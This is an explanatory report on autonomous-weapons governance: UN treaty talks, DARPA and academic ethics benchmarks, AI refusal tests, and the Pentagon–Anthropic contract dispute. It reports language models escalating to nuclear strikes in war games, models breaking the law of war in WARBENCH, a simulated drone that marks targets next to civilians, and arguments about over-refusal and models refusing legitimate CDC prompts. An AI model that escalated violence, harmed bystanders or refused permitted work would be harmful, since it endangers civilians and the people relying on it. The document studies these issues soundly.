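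These deletions are hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's own rules. In *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a dispatch for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Tan Jingjing (2026) reports the Post's observation that several provisions of Directive 3000.09 resemble those the Americans helped to remove. The Pentagon also made "reliable" and "traceable" two of its five AI principles in 2020. American officials may have wanted to avoid international commitments, which they could not later rewrite as they could the directive. The State Department did not answer the Post's questions. Tan's dispatch does not mention China's position on any of the deleted provisions.

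France told the preparatory meeting that further points were missing, including limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission settings. France uses a similar criterion to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable weapons. The experts could not agree on these limits even in a non-binding document.

### Who wanted a treaty

By then 76 states, 70 of them parties to the CCW, supported negotiating binding rules. Austria complained that important paragraphs had been deleted at the last minute, but wanted to use the remaining text as the basis for a protocol. It thought another mandate only for discussion would settle nothing. Switzerland also wanted a treaty and was willing to combine binding and non-binding parts. Panama suggested cutting the meetings to at most five days if states only meant to repeat the discussions of the past ten years.

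The United States asked for several more years and for smaller groups to work on legal and technical questions. India wanted governments to keep discussing the agreed elements and to avoid stigmatising new technology.

On 29 October 2026, 163 states in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted for a resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China and eight others abstained. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed the 2024 resolution, which asked for less. The pressure on Geneva is somewhat weaker than the 163 votes suggest, since a government can support a resolution in New York without contributing anything to the talks that follow.

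There were several proposals for the experts' next mandate before the Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for a protocol within a year, as did campaigners. Løvold (2026) sets out the seven countries' terms in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable, described in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

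| | Intended result | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Seven countries | A draft protocol | 25 days of negotiation in 2027 |
| Schialer | A draft protocol | 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028 |
| United States | A non-binding instrument | Five years |
| Mandate adopted | An instrument of undecided legal status | Two years, to 2028 |

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Russia blocked the agenda on the first morning of the conference by objecting to observers taking part, including the European Union and campaign groups. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. The conference went into closed-door consultations because of the dispute.

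Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, gives the best account of what followed. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), he reports that early in the week a clear majority backed a protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegations had put every operative part of the proposal in square brackets, the diplomatic sign for wording in dispute. They had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments".

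On Friday afternoon a "framework protocol" appeared on the screen, which puzzled delegates because the CCW is itself a framework for protocols. Over the next few hours the proposal changed to a protocol, then to an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning the draft read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone from the draft by half past three.

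Løvold wanted a different result, and he relied on talk in the corridors when he reported that the Russians lacked instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. But the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, also said that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak. Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, reported that around 100 countries had supported binding rules within a fairly short time and named the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents.

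A mandate to negotiate would not by itself have produced a treaty, because Russia could still have rejected the protocol in 2028 under the consensus rule. But it would have committed delegations to work on rules meant to bind them. Under the mandate they accepted, a government can spend two years helping to write the text and then argue that it was only meant as guidance.

### What the mandate commits states to

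The expert group has to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028 and recommend its legal status. Anews reports that a binding protocol remains an option. Thöni expects the discussions to clarify which weapons humanitarian law prohibits and which lawful ones states can regulate.

Governments have promised to work on a document, but not that it will ban anything. They remain free to build and use autonomous weapons in the meantime. Any party can veto the document's content and any later proposal to make it binding.

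The mandate is still a small advance on 2021, when the experts only had to elaborate "possible measures". They now have to produce a single instrument, and Russia, China and the United States have all accepted the description of the weapons that they will start from. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", though she had wanted more. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

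Løvold thinks that states serious about a treaty must now pursue one elsewhere. Governments did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, writing bans without requiring consensus. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could settle what meaningful human control requires for its members and might put some pressure on the companies that supply them, but it would do little to protect people attacked by any of those three countries' armies.

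### The military AI summit and the US–China dialogue

Governments have tried weaker commitments outside the UN. The third summit on responsible AI in the military domain took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a non-binding declaration of 20 principles, which cover human responsibility, clear chains of command and testing. Neither the United States nor China signed it, although the United States had endorsed the previous summit's document in Seoul in 2024.

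The United States and China have made more progress on nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them. This met part of a 2021 recommendation by the American commission on AI, but Russia did not join the agreement.

After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Such a channel would not place any limit on American drones, but it could be useful if one lost track of its position and hit a Chinese ship, because American officials could explain the error before China decided how to respond.

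### Ethics in the machine as a substitute for control

No state appears to have proposed replacing human control with ethics built into a machine. In 2014 Arkin made the case to diplomats in Geneva for lethal robots that obey the law, and some governments have since used parts of his argument. A 2018 American working paper argued that autonomous functions could spare civilians, for example through munitions that deactivate themselves or robots that need not fire in self-defence. The United States presented these as aids to compliance and kept its standard of human judgment. Russia also claims that the weapons can reduce harm, but relies on human control to keep them lawful. China's 2021 paper directs its call for ethical norms at governments and the people who develop and use the technology.

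The reference to ethics that the experts deleted in September was about how people use the weapons, and nobody had asked for an ethical governor in the weapons themselves.

A proposal to rely on a machine's restraint would be difficult to defend in Geneva, because inspectors would find that restraint at least as hard to verify as a requirement for human approval. If a rule that weapons must be explainable had survived, it might have hindered ethically trained weapons as well as carelessly designed ones.

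States also have little need to make the proposal at present. If the rule on human review had survived and become binding, a government that wanted to keep attacking under jamming would have had a reason to ask for an exemption. The obvious argument for one would have been that its munition could recognise civilians and call off its own attack. Without that rule, the government can call the planner's choices earlier that day indirect human control, and it doesn't have to show that the munition can do either.

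## Defence research on building and testing ethical machines

A government that claimed its munition could recognise civilians and call off its own attack would need to show that it could. In *Ethics*, a paper for the US Naval War College, Coffey (2021) pointed out that the American commission on AI had made "proper" testing a condition for using autonomous weapons but had said very little about what proper testing was. Coffey, an Army officer, thought such questions had only qualitative answers. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the Pentagon, has since looked for numerical answers.

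### DARPA's attempt to measure ethics

In January 2024 DARPA asked for proposals for a programme called ASIMOV, named after Isaac Asimov, the novelist who devised the laws of robotics. Its contractors design benchmarks that measure how ethically difficult a situation is and how well a particular weapon handles it. The programme does not build weapons or write software for them. The call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (DARPA, 2024), compares this approach to the "technology readiness levels" that engineers use to describe how mature an invention is. A future weapon might have an "autonomy readiness level" for each of the Pentagon's five AI principles, which include "responsible" and "governable".

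DARPA chose autonomous weapons as the hardest test of such a benchmark. It says that the guidelines for these weapons, such as Directive 3000.09, leave no room for error, but the directive requires only that failures stay at "acceptable levels".

The plan had two one-year phases. In the first, contractors would break the five principles down into things a computer can measure, and try these measures on existing software in simulation. The second would add harder scenarios, including perfidy, in which an enemy pretends to have protected status to attack. DARPA also set targets for the benchmarks themselves.

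| Measure | Meaning | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of scenarios that the benchmark can assess | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability | Share of slightly varied scenarios that get the right score | 68% | 95% |
| Compactness | How far contractors can cut the number of inputs and keep 90% of the first phase's coverage | None | To be decided |

DARPA defines repeatability in two ways. In its worked example, repeatability is the share of a scenario's variants that get the *same* score, so 30 out of 50 is 60%. In its list of targets, it is the share that get the *correct* score. A benchmark that gave every weapon top marks would be perfectly repeatable by the first definition. The second requires someone to know the correct ethical score in advance, and nobody does for proportionality, a problem Lucas's test also had. DARPA set up an advisory group on ethics and law to review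 the scenarios and results. That is sensible, but where the law gives no clear answer, the benchmark will measure how far a weapon agrees with the group.

*ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (ASU News, 2025) lists seven contractors that had signed up by December 2024: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales, which is working with Arizona State University. *Military takes on question of when AI is the right thing* (Military & Aerospace Electronics) puts CoVar's contract at $8 million. According to Duality, which supplies CoVar's simulator, CoVar represents each scenario and the commander's intent as a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. Saab uses a language model to vary a scenario in small steps and find which changes disrupt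 a weapon's behaviour.

T. J. Klausutis, who manages the programme, said in an announcement by DARPA (2024), "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". DARPA's programme page, *ASIMOV*, lists aims but no results.

### A drone that ignored the bystanders

The most detailed published benchmark of this kind is in *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes Kitware. They credit DARPA with funding their work. They do not name ASIMOV, but they use its readiness levels and the same five principles, so the benchmark is probably a product of that programme.

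They divide the principles into 43 key attributes, such as telling civilians from enemies, and divide those attributes into 121 kinds of behaviour. The lowest level consists of 135 "observables", facts that a computer can read from the log of a simulated flight, such as whether the drone detected a certain vehicle. Each observable has a table that converts the conditions of the flight into an ethical difficulty between 0 and 100. These are some of the values for detecting vehicles.

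| Difficulty | Hours from solar noon | Rain level | Fog level | Altitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 m |
| 20 | 0.89 | 1 | 1 | 1,100 m |
| 30 | 1.78 | 2 | 2 | 1,700 m |
| 50 | 3.56 | 4 | 4 | 2,900 m |
| 100 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 6,000 m |

The lowest rating sets the difficulty of the whole flight. With rain at level 1, fog at level 2, an altitude of 3,000 metres and five hours until noon, the difficulty is 20, which is the rating for the light rain. Diller and colleagues reason that a success should certify a drone only for the easiest condition it faced.

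This is a cautious way to treat a success, but it makes the ratings misleading. If it isn't raining, a flight at 6,000 metres in the thickest fog, eight hours from noon, has a difficulty of 10, the same as a flight at 500 metres on a clear midday. The factors in this table also measure how hard it is to see a vehicle, not how hard it is to decide what to do about it, though other parts of the benchmark vary the number of civilians and how close they are.

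A drone that passes an observable gets a score equal to that observable's difficulty. If it fails, it gets no score, and this lowers its "confidence", the share of observables it has passed. Its score for a group of observables is the lowest score it got on any it passed. Diller and colleagues give an example with three observables, of difficulty 30, 80 and 50. In the first run the drone passes all three, so it scores 30 with 100% confidence. In the second it fails the easiest one, so it scores 50 with 67% confidence.

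So the drone's readiness level goes up because it failed an observable. Diller and colleagues point this out, so they report the two numbers together. A sales brochure that quoted only the readiness level would make the worse run look better, even if the failed observable was "does not mark a target beside civilians".

For a demonstration, Diller and colleagues simulated a small drone that searches for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, and marks what it finds. Across 215 set-ups, the drone recognised both targets and civilians well and usually accomplished its mission. But it kept marking targets that had civilians close by, even in set-ups rated low in difficulty. They conclude that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be.

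A careful reader of the design could have predicted the failure, because none of the conditions they list for marking a target concerns bystanders. The conditions cover the software's confidence level, whether it has detected the object from several angles and whether it has labelled the object consistently. The benchmark still helps locate the fault. The drone could detect the civilians but had no instruction to act on that information, so a better camera would not have helped. A harder test of the method would be a weapon whose designers had tried to protect bystanders and had partly succeeded.

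Extending the benchmark to other weapons would be slow, since experts have to build each breakdown largely by hand. Diller and colleagues also acknowledge that a simulation can't measure some important things, such as whether a physical kill switch works.

### Who sets the weights

An official who wants one overall score has to decide how much each part counts. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) try to derive these weights from the simulation. They work at the University of New South Wales and received some of their funding from the US Department of Defense. They assume that good measures of ethical qualities such as proportionality already exist, and ask only how to combine them when thousands of simulated decisions leave no time to consult a commander.

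They assume that a quantity that hardly varies carries little information and should count for less. They accept that casualties should therefore get less weight if they are high in every scenario. That may be a reasonable way to choose between options with equally high casualties, but it is a perverse way to judge a weapon, because a weapon that always killed many people would have those deaths discounted.

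In an invented example, an autonomous weapon faces two types of situation. The first scores 15 for protecting the weapon's own side and 4 for proportionality, and the second scores 8 and 10. Three formulas for the weights give these totals.

| Weight on protecting own forces | Weight on proportionality | First situation | Second situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 46% | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| 50% | 50% | 9.50 | 9.00 |
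| 7% | 93% | 4.77 | 9.86 |

The ranking flips when the weight on protecting one's own forces falls below about 46%, so which situation the weapon looks more suitable for depends on the formula. Only the last row uses human judgment. An expert guesses how the variation in each score will divide between the two situations, and the formula gives more weight to the score with the less accurate guess. Proportionality gets 93% of the weight because the expert guessed wrong about it, not because anyone said it mattered 13 times as much as the safety of the troops.

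Akay and colleagues suggest that a weapon could also use the method in the field to calculate its own weights before deciding whether to fire. A lawyer would find it much harder to object to weights calculated a second before firing than to Arkin's table of permitted damage, which is available before a mission.

### Questions instead of scores

Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group tried something less ambitious in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (2021), by Kate Devitt, Michael Gan, Jason Scholz and Robert Bolia. It grew out of a workshop in Canberra in 2019 and is not government policy. The method sorts the questions that a project has to answer under five headings. For the munition over the supply road, they might be:

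- Responsibility: who answers for the launch, and who for the software?
- Governance: how do people control the munition once the enemy jams its link?
- Trust: on what evidence should an operator rely on its recognition of lorries?
- Law: how will its users comply with the law of armed conflict?
- Traceability: what record will investigators have if it hits the villagers?

A project team works through a checklist and a risk matrix. If the risks are high enough, the team must also write a formal plan for dealing with the legal and ethical problems.

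An army could not use the answers to rank two competing munitions the way it could with readiness levels. But the answers are in words, so an outsider can see where an argument is weak. The method's weakness is that a team in a hurry can fill in a checklist without changing the weapon.

Cadets on a philosophy course at the US Military Academy at West Point have been trying out software that gives them tactical problems involving autonomous weapons and scores the ethics of their decisions. According to DVIDS's *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), a report from a military news service, the aim is to teach the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that American policy requires. The software trains future commanders and does not build ethical restraints into the weapons themselves.

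### A weapon that only refuses

In *The Humanitarian Imperative for Minimally-Just AI in Weapons* (2021), Scholz, one of the Australian authors, and Jai Galliott, an Australian military ethicist, argue that engineers could start with a weapon that recognises a few things it must never attack, such as a hospital marked with a red cross or a soldier who is surrendering. They say engineers should not wait for a machine that can judge whether an attack is right. People would still choose the targets, and the weapon would refuse only the clearly unlawful ones.

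This avoids the hardest problems with Arkin's governor, because the weapon does not have to identify combatants or weigh civilian lives against military advantage. An army could also build the same refusal into weapons that people control, such as an ordinary guided missile, where it would catch the crew's mistakes.

Suppose an army proposes 1,000 attacks, 20 of which would mistakenly hit protected objects. The weapon recognises 95% of protected objects and wrongly detects one in 2% of lawful attacks. It therefore blocks 19 of the 20 unlawful attacks (20 × 0.95) and about 20 of the 980 lawful ones (980 × 0.02). About half of the attacks it blocks are lawful, because protected objects are so rare among the targets. Most commanders would probably accept this, since they can often attack a lawful target later, while nobody can rebuild a hospital in time to treat its patients. A commander might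 not accept it when the target is firing on their troops.

If the enemy notices and paints red crosses on 200 of its ammunition stores and command posts, the weapon detects 190 of these emblems and blocks those attacks. It also blocks about 16 of the other 780 lawful attacks.

| | Emblems used honestly | Enemy marks 200 lawful targets |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful attacks stopped | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
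| Lawful attacks blocked | About 20 of 980 | About 206 of 980 |
| Share of refusals that are correct | 49% | 8% |

The hospitals are as safe as before, but the army can no longer carry out about a fifth of its lawful attacks. Misusing the emblem violates the law, and painting a cross on an ammunition store does not give it a hospital's protection. Human crews face the same trick, but they can consider the emblem alongside other evidence, such as a report of shells being carried out of the door. If a weapon never attacks anything marked with the emblem, the enemy can reliably shield lawful targets by painting it on them.

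The army could let officers overrule the refusals. They would then have to check about 225 refusals to find the 19 correct ones, and after a few dozen false crosses they might stop looking closely. If they switched the function off, the weapon would hit all 20 protected objects. A list of hospital coordinates would be harder for the enemy to fake, if someone kept it up to date and the weapon could determine its own position.

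The 95% figure is also more plausible for an emblem than for a surrender, because a red cross on a roof is meant to be seen from the air, while surrender has no single agreed signal. Such a weapon would not have protected the thirty villagers on the supply road, since their lorry carried no mark.

### What a proof covers

Formal verification can cover every situation within a defined model, whereas tests only sample the situations that a weapon might encounter. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, applied formal verification to a program similar to Arkin's governor. The program predicts the outcome of each action open to a robot and discards all but the least harmful. The researchers used a model checker, software that checks every possible run of a program for violations of a stated rule.

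In their example, which does not involve weapons, a robot and two people stand along one side of a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. At each step, each person has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The robot's task is to reach a goal on the other side, but it can stop a person from falling in by getting in the way.

The checker proved that the robot always reaches its goal. It also proved that whenever the robot believes a person is in danger, and believes it has a safe path to them, that person does not fall. Dennis and colleagues could not prove that nobody ever falls, because the hole is sometimes between the robot and the person it needs to reach.

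The word "believes" limits what such a proof could guarantee about a weapon. An engineer might prove that a munition never attacks while its software holds the belief that the target is protected. That would be valuable because it rules out programming errors, such as a check that runs too late. But the sensors of the munition over the supply road detect only a canvas cover. Its software never forms the belief that civilians are underneath, so the munition attacks even though the proof is correct.

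The proof also applies only to the program that the checker examined. Dennis and colleagues rewrote an earlier robot's software in another programming language and replaced the physical world with the grid. In the earlier physical experiments, the robot tried to save two "people", played by other small robots. It rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. Some of the difference in results came from noise and from which robot happened to move first.

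None of this contradicts the theorem of Englert and colleagues that no method can find the faults in every possible program. The grid has few squares and the robot few moves, so the checker can examine every case. Engineers could keep the part of a weapon that enforces the rules equally small and verify it, but they cannot verify the image-recognition software that supplies its input, because nobody can write down in logic what a civilian looks like from every angle.

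### Correcting a learned system

Software that learns is usually better at recognition and movement than software built from written rules, so several recent designs put rules around a learned system. *Mechanical Conscience* (Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter between a learned policy, which picks each action, and the motors that carry it out. The filter is meant for machines in general, especially groups of them, not specifically for weapons.

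In their scheme, each rule becomes a function that measures how badly an action breaks it. The filter then replaces the proposed action with the one that minimises

(change from the proposed action)² + η × (weighted sum of violations),

where η is a number that sets how strongly the filter corrects.

Suppose a drone's learned policy proposes to fly 20 metres from a hospital, but the rule requires at least 100 metres. If the violation is the number of metres short of 100, with a weight of 1, the filter picks the distance *x* that minimises (*x* − 20)² + η(100 − *x*). The answer is *x* = 20 + η/2, up to a maximum of 100. With η at 100, the drone flies 70 metres from the hospital, which is still 30 metres too close. It obeys the rule only when η is at least 160.

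The filter therefore produces a compromise, while Arkin's governor either permits an attack or forbids it. Compromise makes sense for a route or a speed, where a small change helps a little, but not for the decision to release a bomb, which is yes or no. One advantage of the filter is that engineers can add it to a learned policy without understanding how the policy works, and can read the filter's rules even if they cannot read the policy. The filter also keeps a running total of violations, called "mechanical guilt", which resembles the number in Arkin's ethical adaptor. Like the governor, it depends on the sensors to detect a hospital.

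### Language models in simulated crises

Since 2023 researchers have also been testing large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in military roles. An early and influential study is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, who tested five models. In each simulation, eight copies of one model governed eight fictional countries for 14 turns, choosing from a list of actions from diplomacy to nuclear attack. Some simulations began in peace, others with an invasion or a cyber attack.

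All five models, which are now obsolete, built up arms against each other and escalated, often in ways that were hard to predict. In a few cases they used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 without the training that makes a chatbot follow instructions and avoid harm, which suggests that this training matters.

Newer models have also been aggressive in war games. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in about 95% of the 21 games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model chose to give way or withdraw, and threats were more likely to provoke the other side than to restrain it.

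A single launch in a game like this shows that a model can choose to launch, but the game is a poor guide to how often a fielded system would do so. The researcher writes the rules, the list of moves and the description of the crisis, and a different list might change the outcome. No army has said that it would let a chatbot run a country. A headquarters would more likely use one to draft options for its staff, who can reject them but may also come to trust them too much.

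A reassuring result would not prove much either, because a model that used nuclear weapons in 13% of games would have about a 5% chance of using none in 21 games. A language model's behaviour when playing a head of state is also not evidence of whether the image software in a munition can distinguish a bus from a troop carrier.

### Testing refusals

Other researchers ask only whether a model will refuse a request that breaks the law of war. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports an experiment that tested eight models on 322 prompts, such as requests for advice on attacking civilians or using banned weapons. Most models refused more than 90% of the prompts, and the best, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, refused over 98%. Some models explained which rule the request would break, while others just declined.

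These figures are impressive for models that nobody had trained as military lawyers, but the prompts asked for blatantly unlawful acts. An officer who plans an unlawful strike seldom describes it as one. A request to find the best time to hit lorries on the supply road looks lawful, but whether the strike is lawful depends on who is in the lorries. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) makes this objection to measuring legal behaviour by refusals, and instead has models choose a series of actions as a simulated conflict develops.

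*WARBENCH* (2026) examined what newer models do when they accept a military task. It put 136 scenarios to a range of models and recorded both refusals and violations of the law in their answers. The refusal rates of four of them were:

| Model | Refusal rate | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18.4% | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3% | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.1% | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2.9% | 4 |

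Every model gave some answers that broke the law. Disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations, attacks on protected sites 27% and indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19%. The larger models mostly avoided flagrant crimes but made mistakes on questions such as proportionality, where a strike served several military aims at once. Smaller models, of the kind that could run on a drone or a soldier's tablet, made more basic mistakes, which is a problem for using them in weapons that must work without a radio link.

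*WARBENCH* also found no connection between how often a model refused and how well it kept to the law. No model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet states, although these were as violent as the others. A model with only four refusals in total could easily miss one region by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation when every model misses the same region. This pattern suggests that the models were reacting partly to where a war takes place and not only to how the law applies to it.

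Some developers of military software see a language model's refusal to answer mainly as a defect. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested 31 public and three military models on questions written by veterans of the US Army and special forces. They argue that safety training makes models refuse many legitimate questions, which can endanger soldiers who need a quick answer, and they want closed military models that never refuse.

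They object to false alarms, like the 20 lawful attacks that the minimal weapon blocked. A model that never refuses anything would avoid those errors, but it would also let through the 19 unlawful attacks that the weapon stopped, and the officers reading its output would have to catch them all.

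## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over a model trained to refuse

FitzGerald and colleagues wanted military language models that never refuse a request. Separately, the Pentagon has asked its suppliers for a contractual right to use their models for anything the law allows. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would not grant this right for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026 Hegseth excluded the company from defence work as a "supply-chain risk". A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one version of the exclusion in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld another in September.

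### From the first contract to "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through Anthropic's partner companies. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI won contracts with the same ceiling, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

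Claude Gov had a looser usage policy than the public version. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits did not trouble the Pentagon at first. Its security agency cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and Judge Lin found no sign that anyone in the department considered the company a supply-chain risk before late February 2026.

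In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth's January strategy then extended that demand to every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

### How a model learns to refuse

The usage policy and the model's training are separate. The policy is like a hire-car agreement that forbids driving above a certain speed but doesn't stop the car from going faster. Training is more like a speed limiter, though a much less exact one.

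A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text. At that stage it will continue a bomb recipe as readily as a poem. Developers then train it further, and some use written principles to do so, such as an instruction to prefer the answer that is less likely to help someone commit violence. In a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022 as "constitutional AI", the training has three steps:

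1. The model answers a prompt, criticises its own answer against one of the principles and rewrites it. Engineers train the model on the rewritten answers.
2. The model produces pairs of answers to new prompts, and a model judges which answer in each pair fits the principles better. Engineers use these judgments to build a program that scores answers.
3. They adjust the main model so that it gives high-scoring answers more often, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

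In the ideal case, the third step multiplies the odds of each answer by e^(score/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 20% of the time, a refusal scores 3 points more than compliance, and β is 1. The odds of refusal start at 1 to 4. Multiplying them by e³, or about 20, raises them to about 5 to 1, so the model refuses about 83% of the time. With a gap of 6 points, it would refuse about 99% of the time.

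Training makes a refusal more likely but never certain. The model also learns to refuse requests that resemble those in its training, so it can refuse things its developers never considered, including some that are harmless.

Besides training and contract terms, Anthropic's public version of Claude has a third layer of control, software that watches for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. According to Judge Lin's order, the equivalent software on Claude Gov only records risk scores. It cannot affect the model, and Anthropic cannot see the scores or the customer's prompts. Anthropic also has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on Pentagon systems.

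An officer who asked Claude Gov to run an autonomous weapon would therefore break the contract, but the model might comply. Conversely, the model's training might lead it to decline to help with a cyber operation that the contract allows.

### Which limits came from where

Lawyers and officials have often failed to distinguish these layers. Only one of the four main episodes or limits on record involves a model that refused anything.

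| Episode or limit | Source | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), 2025 | The public version of Claude | The model refused some prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem |
| Fully autonomous weapons | Contract | Anthropic could not enforce the ban technically |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Contract | The same |
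| An overseas military operation | A question from an Anthropic executive to a software supplier | Claude did not refuse, and the company told the Pentagon that it had no objection |

The CDC was not using Claude Gov, so the refusals came from the public version. Judge Lin does not describe the prompts, but a disease agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous pathogens, and such questions can look suspicious coming from the public. She also doesn't say whether training or the monitoring software caused the refusals, and the public version has both. Nothing in her order suggests that the CDC thought Anthropic had acted maliciously or even carelessly.

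The operation was the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, according to press reports that Anthropic submitted to the appeals court. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that an Anthropic executive had questioned whether this use of Claude was proper, but he did not name any step Anthropic had taken to stop it. Judge Lin could not tell from the record whether the executive was worried about law, morality or Claude's competence.

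### The breakdown of February 2026

Michael and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged emails and draft contract terms from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. Judge Lin describes the private talks as consistently respectful. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, but the offer understandably worried the Pentagon, because an officer in the middle of an operation would reasonably take it to mean that the company had to approve the next step.

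Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to make it supply Claude without the limits.

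Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. In his own post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and of seeking a veto over military operations. He also forbade any company that does business with the military from having commercial dealings with Anthropic, even for work unrelated to defence.

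The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two different statutes. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic (2026) says in its brief to the appeals court that it received one of the determinations only on 19 March, ten days after it had sued.

### The case for each side

The Pentagon's case rests partly on reliability. A commander needs to know that a tool will do its job, and nobody can list in advance everything a trained model will refuse to do. If a staff relied on Claude to match aircraft with targets and it refused halfway through a raid, the crews could die. At the hearing in Washington on 19 May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

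The rest of the case is about authority. Voters elect the president, the president appoints the secretary, and Congress makes the law, but nobody elected Anthropic's managers. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, as saying that control over the military belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but objects that a supplier of essential software creates uncertainty in operations when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

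Anthropic agrees that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and its objection to autonomous weapons is about what its product can do. Amodei said that such weapons may prove critical for national defence, but that today's leading models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He told Michael that Anthropic set its limits because it knows how these models fail, not to second-guess how the Pentagon runs its operations. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. A model could piece together everyone's movements from records the government already holds, while an analyst can do this for only a few people.

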